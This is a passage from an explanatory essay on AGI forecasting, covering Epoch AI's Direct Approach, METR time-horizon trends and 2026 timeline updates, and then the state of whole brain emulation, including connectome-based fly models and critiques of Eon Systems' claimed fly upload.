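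That meets one of Karnofsky's conditions, but it doesn't connect the curve to the brain. The formula doesn't specify the loss at which a model could run a laboratory, or give any reason to think this happens at 10¹⁵ operations per second. Cotra used biology to make that connection, and anyone who forecasts without biology needs another way to make it.

### The Direct Approach

In 2023 Epoch AI proposed to get the endpoint from the scaling law itself, in a method it called the Direct Approach. Imagine a judge who reads a text and has to decide whether a person or a model wrote it. The removable part of the loss is also the average evidence that each token gives a perfect judge. The smaller it is, the more text the judge needs:

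tokens needed = s × ln(odds) / removable loss

The odds are how sure the judge wants to be, and s is how many times more text a real human judge needs than a perfect one. Epoch AI reasoned that if nobody can tell a model's scientific papers from a scientist's, the model can do the scientist's written work. This gives an upper limit, because a model can be useful without passing for a person.

By Hoffmann's formula, a model trained with as much computation as Llama 3's largest has a removable loss of about 0.12. A perfect judge who wants odds of ten to one needs 2.3 / 0.12, or about 19 tokens. Training a model to go undetected for a 7,000-token paper takes about 10³¹ FLOP if human judges need 50 times as much text as a perfect judge, and about 10⁴² FLOP if they are as good as a perfect judge.

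So one guess about human readers changes the answer by eleven orders of magnitude, roughly the gap between Cotra's short-horizon and evolution anchors. At the measured growth rate of effective compute, that moves the date by about eleven years. The method also extrapolates the scaling law far beyond the models used to derive it, and it assumes that imitating written text captures what matters about the work. With its original settings, Epoch AI's calculator put the median date for transformative AI in the early 2030s.

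### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures ability directly. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's *time horizon* as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model is predicted to complete with a given reliability. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of two hours should succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours.

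To find the horizon, testers run each model about eight times on every task, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, and fit a curve to its successes against the logarithm of the human time. The curve has the form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes on the task, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and b is how quickly the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1 and h is 8 hours, the model has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding at 2-hour tasks, so its 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of its 50 per cent horizon.

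METR's time horizon measures what a finished model can do, while Cotra's horizon *length* is the wait for feedback in training. A model can get feedback every second during training and still learn to complete a day's programming. Another could get its only reward at the end of ten-hour tasks and learn so little that its time horizon is ten minutes. A time horizon of hours therefore doesn't show which of Cotra's anchors was right.

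In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, reported that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold at METR's earlier doubling time of seven months.

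To turn this into a date, a forecaster has to choose the horizon at which a model counts as AGI, or as some other milestone:

months = doubling time × log₂(required horizon / current horizon)

| Required 50% horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | Autumn 2028 | Mid-2030 |
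| Three working years (6,000 hours) | Early 2029 | Mid-2031 |

The required horizon replaces the biological anchor and is just as much a guess. At the faster rate, though, a horizon ten times too short makes the forecast date only a year too early. Requiring 80 per cent reliability would make the date about seven months later if the ratio in the earlier example held.

The doubling time has proved more robust than the horizons. When ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. A systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, which would shift a forecast date by about four months. But ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

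Equal steps on METR's scale aren't always equally hard. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models moved through the easier range around 2023 and 2024, which may account for part of the apparent acceleration then. It can't explain the rapid growth since, because difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes.

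Cotra, who now works at METR, has found even short-range forecasts difficult. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, she guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had scored about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours, and she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities again* in response. The horizon measured in November was 27 hours, close to her guess, but METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

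A larger doubt is whether programming is representative of other work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people share the graph as a sign that AI will soon replace many knowledge workers, although the tasks it covers are in software engineering. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily train models by rewarding correct ones.

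METR's November tests included work that is harder to check. The models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

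### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, long relied on METR's horizons. Its first milestone is an *automated coder*, an AI that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that a new model had impressed him enough that he cut the 80 per cent horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

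A threshold that can fall by two-thirds in a few months isn't a reliable basis for a forecast, and the group soon looked for others. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They preferred to extrapolate *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers, and assumed that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast today and the interval is six months, it will make them 9 times as fast in two years. Forecasters still have to choose a threshold for uplift.

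On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Five days later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone (2^0.8 is about 1.7). Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4 per cent.

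They now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Most of their simpler extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, while their full model, adjusted to fit the 1.7-fold figure, gives a median of February 2027. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that before 2028 AI will be able to do all white-collar work, the milestone closest to AGI. These forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows development.

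| Forecast | What replaces the biological anchor | Milestone and date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Approach, 2023 | Writing that readers can't tell from a person's | Transformative AI, early 2030s |
| *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026 | Growth in time horizons, expected to slow in 2026 or 2027 | AGI, median about 2029 |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2026 | An 80% horizon of one year | Automated coder, mid-2028 |
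| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI's effect on the speed of AI research | Superhuman AI researcher, 2027; all white-collar work, 35 to 65% before 2028 |

The evidence for the newest forecast is the hardest for outsiders to check. Anyone can repeat Cotra's calculation from published numbers, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it. If the true speed-up were at the bottom of METR's range, 1.3 times in total, AI would account for a speed-up of only about 1.2 times.

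## Brain emulation as a route to AGI and as a forecast

Whole brain emulation would produce AGI by copying a working brain into a computer. Its builders would need to know how each kind of neuron behaves and which neurons connect, but they wouldn't have to train a mind from scratch or understand how the brain reasons.

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for brain emulation in 2008. They distinguished emulation, which reproduces what happens inside a system, from simulation, which only matches its outputs. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. If you asked the model about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

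Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap estimated that emulating a brain with simple spiking neurons would take about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and that modelling the detailed electrical behaviour of every neuron would take about 10²². It projected that if computers kept improving at the usual rate, a million dollars would buy enough computing power for the first in 2019 and for the second in 2033. In 2026 a million dollars buys perhaps thirty B200 chips, which together perform less than 10¹⁷ operations per second, so hardware has not yet reached the level projected for 2019. But the lack of biological data has held emulation back far more than the hardware has.

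### Mapping, recording and simulating

Mapping a brain destroys it. Researchers harden the tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a *connectome*, a map of the neurons and the connections between them.

Any recording of that brain has to be made earlier, while the animal is alive. Electrodes can detect single spikes, but from at most a few thousand neurons at once. Researchers can also make neurons glow when active and film them through a microscope. This method covers many more neurons but is usually too slow to detect every spike.

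Modellers then write equations for the neurons, connect them according to the map, and adjust the unknown values until the model's output matches the recordings. They must also give the model a body, real or virtual, because an animal's movements change what it senses.

A map alone leaves most of those numbers unknown. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, describes a connectome as a large table of how many synapses run from each neuron to each other one. In a simple model, a spike changes the next neuron's voltage by:

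change in voltage = n × w

Here n is the number of synapses, which the map provides, and w is the effect of a single synapse, which it omits. Suppose ten synapses connect two neurons, and the receiving neuron fires if its voltage rises by 7 millivolts. If w is 0.8 millivolts, the voltage rises by 8 and the neuron fires, but if w is 0.5, the voltage rises by only 5 and it doesn't. Two brains that differed only in w would therefore have identical maps but behave differently. The map also omits the delay at each synapse and the threshold of each neuron.

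Recordings narrow the possible settings but don't determine them. If the neuron in this example stayed silent, a modeller would learn only that w was below 0.7, or that the threshold was higher than 7. Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* that many different settings can explain the same activity, and that more data of the same kind doesn't remove the ambiguity. They want researchers to image the molecules at each synapse, measure how the same tissue responds when stimulated, and train a program to predict the response from the image. Modellers could then apply the program to brains nobody has recorded. The paired images and recordings needed for training don't exist yet. The group suggests starting with the retina, where a failure would be most informative.

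Learning rules are harder to find. Two synapses can look the same and have the same strength, yet one may strengthen and the other weaken when the neurons they connect fire together. An electron microscope can't show this difference directly, because it captures each synapse only once, after death. An emulation without the right rules might behave normally for a few minutes, but it couldn't learn a job, so it wouldn't be AGI.

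### Progress since the 2008 roadmap

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the amount of data researchers can record from neurons at any moment has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. The cost of mapping one neuron fell from about $16,500 for the original worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. But no one has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once at single-cell resolution.

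| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete, for about ten animals | About 50% |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections unfinished | About 80% |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete | No whole-brain recording of single cells |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the brain | About 1% |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain | Less than a millionth |

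Even these percentages overstate the progress. The zebrafish recordings capture about one image per second, while some of the animal's neurons fire dozens of times a second. In the human sample, researchers have fully checked only 104 of about 16,000 neurons.

Recording is likely to remain the slowest part. The largest mouse recordings measure a million neurons twice a second, for a total of 2 million measurements per second. Measuring every neuron 200 times a second would take 14 billion measurements per second for a mouse and 17 trillion for a person. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the project, puts growth in data collection at roughly fivefold per decade. At that pace, recordings would cover a mouse brain in about 55 years and a human brain in about a century. Emulating a mammal sooner would require inferring most of the activity from structure, which is why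 the proposal by Kording's group matters.

Computing requirements are easier to meet. *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 essay by Schons, the report's project leader, estimates that a human emulation with very simple neurons would need about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. That is 10,000 times Carlsmith's central figure for the computing speed needed to match the brain's abilities, because an emulation has to reproduce every neuron, whether or not its details matter for the task. About 4,500 B200 chips could supply the speed, but the memory would take between 5,000 and 16,000. Schons allows for 20,000 and expects them to spend most of their time moving data. For a mouse, his figure of 5 to 10 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is at least fifty times the one in his group's report, so these estimates are still rough.

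### The worm and the fly

John White and colleagues published the worm's connectome in 1986, after about fifteen years of work. Forty years later nobody has built a faithful emulation of the animal. OpenWorm, a community project launched in 2011, can make a virtual worm crawl, but its simulated neurons drive the body without sensory feedback from it. In 2024 another team released BAAIWorm, which has that feedback, along with detailed models of 136 neurons and a body with 96 muscles. It finds its way to a chemical source in a realistic zigzag but does little else, and its builders had to search for synapse settings that reproduced recorded activity.

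The worm is harder to copy than you might expect from its size. Many of its neurons send graded signals instead of spikes, and it makes more than 300 neuropeptides, small molecules that can carry signals outside synapses. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured the effect on others, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often travelled differently from predictions based on the wiring, partly because of neuropeptides. The worm also bends so much when it crawls freely that researchers can follow less than a third of its neurons.

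Critics of emulation often cite the worm as evidence against the whole idea. Schons replies that modellers have failed for lack of data, since no one has recorded all of a worm's neurons even once. This is a good defence of emulation's feasibility, but it also suggests that progress will be slow, because researchers have had the worm's complete wiring for decades and still lack the rest of the data.

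A simpler approach worked surprisingly well for the fly. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues modelled all of the roughly 140,000 neurons in a fly's brain and gave every neuron the same threshold and timing. They set the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses by a single constant, found by trial and error. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the signal spread to a neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthparts. Experiments on real flies confirmed most of the model's predictions about which neurons drive feeding and grooming.

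The model covers only a few reflexes. Its neurons are silent until someone stimulates them, and they never learn. Flies are also a favourable case, because their wiring is very similar from one animal to the next. Mineault notes that wiring drives much of a fly's behaviour, but learning matters more in the mammalian cortex. A method that works from synapse counts may therefore do much worse on a mouse.

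### Simulations as large as a human brain

In 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics chips. It ran at 1/120th of natural speed. The team had no human connectome, so they estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain. The smallest spot visible in the scan contains thousands of neurons. The team gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, which Schons puts at a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The simulation is good evidence that computers can handle that many simple neurons, but because the team did not copy a brain, it has no bearing on whether a copied brain can think.

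Europe's Human Brain Project had earlier tried to simulate the brain first and fill in the biology along the way. Its founder, Henry Markram, said in a 2009 talk that a detailed model of the human brain was possible within ten years. The European Union launched the project in 2013 with a planned budget of about €1 billion. Within a year, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter objecting to its aims and management. The project then replaced its leadership and focused on shared tools.

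The Human Brain Project had spent about €600 million by the time it ended in 2023. It produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, a computing platform called EBRAINS and thousands of papers, but no working model of a human brain. The best-known simulation by Markram's own group, published in 2015, covered about 31,000 neurons in a rat's cortex. The project's record is strong evidence against his ten-year forecast but weaker evidence against emulation itself, since the project never had the wiring data or recordings that an emulation needs.

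### Eon's virtual fly

On 8 March 2026 Michael Andregg, who runs the San Francisco company Eon Systems, announced that the company had copied a fly into a computer. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) called the result "a real uploaded animal" and said it had "91% behavior accuracy", but did not define the measure. In the company's video, a virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, walks on and eats.

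Two days later, Eon Systems published a more careful technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The brain was Shiu's model (he now works at Eon), and the body was NeuroMechFly, a published simulation with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passed signals from the virtual senses to the brain model, read the activity of a few of its neurons, and turned that activity into commands for the body.

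Eon's staff chose the links between brain and body by hand, including how strongly a taste should stimulate the sensory neurons and how far the fly should turn when a steering neuron fired. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons running from its brain to its nerve cord, which controls the legs, but Eon used only a handful. The leg movements came from separate controllers, which had learned to walk by imitating real flies. A model of the visual system was also running, but Eon admits it was "decorative" and had little effect on behaviour.

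The company compares its method to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. That is a reasonable way to study how a brain controls the body. But walking was the most lifelike behavior in the video, and the connectome didn't generate it. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that the brain model acted as a switch for routines already built into the body. The foundation works to advance brain emulation, but it would want to see whether the model's internal activity matches a fly's and whether the model carries the memories of one particular animal.

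Srinivas Turaga, a group leader at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to the same body in this way might have produced a walking fly. In the same article, *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Shiu conceded that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and preferred to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. His 2024 research provided experimental support for the feeding and grooming circuits, and the video added little to it.

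### The digital sphinx and a fairer test

Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her team showed how misleading a walking virtual fly can be. They connected a model of the worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly's body and called the result a digital sphinx. They fed signals from the fly's legs into the worm's sensory neurons at random. Then they trained an artificial network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at the fly's joints, rewarding it for matching the movements of real flies.

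The sphinx walked realistically. Worms have no legs, so nothing in the worm's wiring could have evolved to control them. The trained network had learned to produce the steps, and it needed the worm model only as a source of rich, changing signals. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told The Transmitter that even 300 neurons give such training enough to work with.

If almost any network can produce lifelike walking after training, lifelike walking is hardly evidence that a particular network is a faithful copy. The same caution applies to *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which used a real fly connectome as the layout of a controller and trained it to move a virtual fly. The result may be a good controller, but training can compensate for errors in the wiring. In September 2026, people posted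 videos online of fly connectomes playing video games. Mineault found that most of those with available code did not really connect sensing to movement through the brain. The fly in the Beat Saber video, for example, was overtrained on a single song.

Cowley suggested a simple control, scrambling the connectome to see whether the behaviour survives. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, ran a version of it in October. They used a newer map of 172,433 neurons that includes the nerve cord, and kept the settings of Shiu's model without any training. Two fixed rules linked the network to a virtual body. One turned smells and approaching objects into sensory signals, and the other turned the firing of leg motor neurons into steps. Twenty simulated flies searched nine walled arenas for 32 sources of odour.

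| Version | Odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 95% |
| Scrambled wiring, same number of connections per neuron | 18% |
| Measured wiring without the mushroom body, a centre for smell and learning | 11% |
| Random walk at the fly's speed | 7% |
| The intact fly's leg commands, replayed with the senses off | 2% |

This is much better evidence than a realistic gait, because the body and the rules were the same for the measured and scrambled wiring. The details of the wiring clearly matter for finding a smell, but they don't make the model a faithful fly. An odour activates 5 to 10 per cent of a certain group of cells in a real fly, but it activated 68 per cent of them in the model until Minnick and colleagues weakened one class of synapse to 15 per cent of its original strength. Stimulating a steering neuron on one side makes a real fly turn towards that side, but in the model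 it increased the drive to the legs on that side, which makes the virtual fly turn away. Only seven of 15 pathways with known functions passed the tests the team had written down in advance. One of the others failed because the map doesn't include electrical connections between neurons.

### When emulation might arrive

Schons bases his forecasts on trends and on conversations with more than 50 researchers.

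| Brain | Date | Cost | His margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly or fish larva | 2029 to 2034 | About $100 million | Not stated |
| Mouse | 2030s | About $1 billion | Up to ten times the cost and ten years later |
| Human | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars | Up to ten times the cost and 20 to 50 years later |

Estimates for emulating a human brain therefore range from the late 2040s to nearly the end of the century. The later rows also assume success with a smaller brain first. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, similarly estimated three to eight years for the fly and zebrafish and a few decades for a human. Anton Arkhipov, an investigator there, wrote the 2025 report with Schons, so the institute's estimate is not independent confirmation.

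The estimates depend on a steep fall in the cost of mapping. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, reported that a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years. Imaging would cost $200 to $300 million, and human corrections another $7 to $21 billion. Schons now thinks it could be done with about five years and $100 million. Researchers can swell brain tissue to twenty times its size, which lets them trace its neurons with ordinary light microscopes, and they can label each neuron with its own combination of proteins. A Google program called PATHFINDER cuts human checking about 80-fold.

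No one has yet mapped a whole mouse brain with these methods. Checking costs about $1,000 per mouse neuron, or $70 billion for the whole brain. To keep a mouse map near $1 billion, the full cost per neuron would have to fall to about $10. A human map at that price would require one cent per neuron. Schons estimates that the first human map alone would cost about $100 billion at current prices for microscopes and storage, even with checking almost automated. He must therefore be assuming that prices will keep falling when he estimates tens of billions for a complete emulation.

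### Why most analysts expect AGI first

Most milestones in the newest AI forecasts described earlier fall between 2027 and the early 2030s, well over a decade before even the optimistic date for a human emulation. Money is one reason for the gap. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, while AI companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

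An AI developer can test a software change within hours or days, but an emulation team has to raise animals, record from them, preserve their brains and image the tissue. If the team finds it needed to label another molecule, it has to start again with a new brain. AI can speed up neuron tracing and help design experiments, but Schons doubts that it can do much about steps limited by chemistry and physics.

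An emulated worker would also be expensive at first. At $2 an hour for each of 20,000 chips, it would cost $40,000 an hour. Moravec raised the same objection to running humanlike machines on supercomputers.

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson expected emulations to arrive within about a century, before people build human-level AI by other means. That order was easier to believe when AI could do few kinds of intellectual work, but AI has since advanced much faster than emulation.

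### A fallback route, but a poor clock

Emulation still supports the claim that AGI is possible. A brain is a physical system that produces general intelligence, so a sufficiently accurate copy should produce it too. If every attempt to design or train an AGI failed, people could in principle keep improving their copies of the brain. Someone who thinks AGI is impossible has to explain why even a perfect copy would fail, for example by arguing that no computer can reproduce what neurons do.

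This argument doesn't provide a date. The date of emulation depends on how quickly people can image tissue, record neurons and learn what their molecules do, and developers who train AI on text and code don't need to do any of this. The inability to emulate a worm is therefore almost no evidence that AGI is far off, just as the inability to build an artificial pigeon in 1903 was no evidence against the aeroplane. Faster progress on connectomes would not show that AGI is close either.

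Emulation sets at most a late limit on when AGI will arrive, similar to the one Karnofsky wanted from the biological anchors. That limit is loose, because it could fall as late as the 2090s by Schons's own margin and depends on somebody paying for the research. If AGI came first, it could help with the research and would probably bring emulation forward. An early emulation would then be a result of AGI and couldn't be used to predict it.

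Emulation would probably come first only if AI progress stalled for well over a decade, or if governments stopped it while allowing brain research to continue. Much greater funding for emulation would help, but teams would still need time to test their methods on flies and mice. The most helpful scientific surprise would be a reliable way to predict a neuron's behaviour and learning rules from images of its molecules, because researchers could then skip most of the recordings. A convincing early sign would be a virtual fly that learned as real flies do, matched their internal activity and stopped working properly when someone scrambled its wiring.

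Even then, AI developers might benefit before the emulators finished. Andregg lists discovering "intelligence algorithms that evolution invented" among the reasons to copy brains. If researchers found out how a mouse learns from so few examples, a developer could try the same principle in an artificial network without waiting for a map of the human brain.
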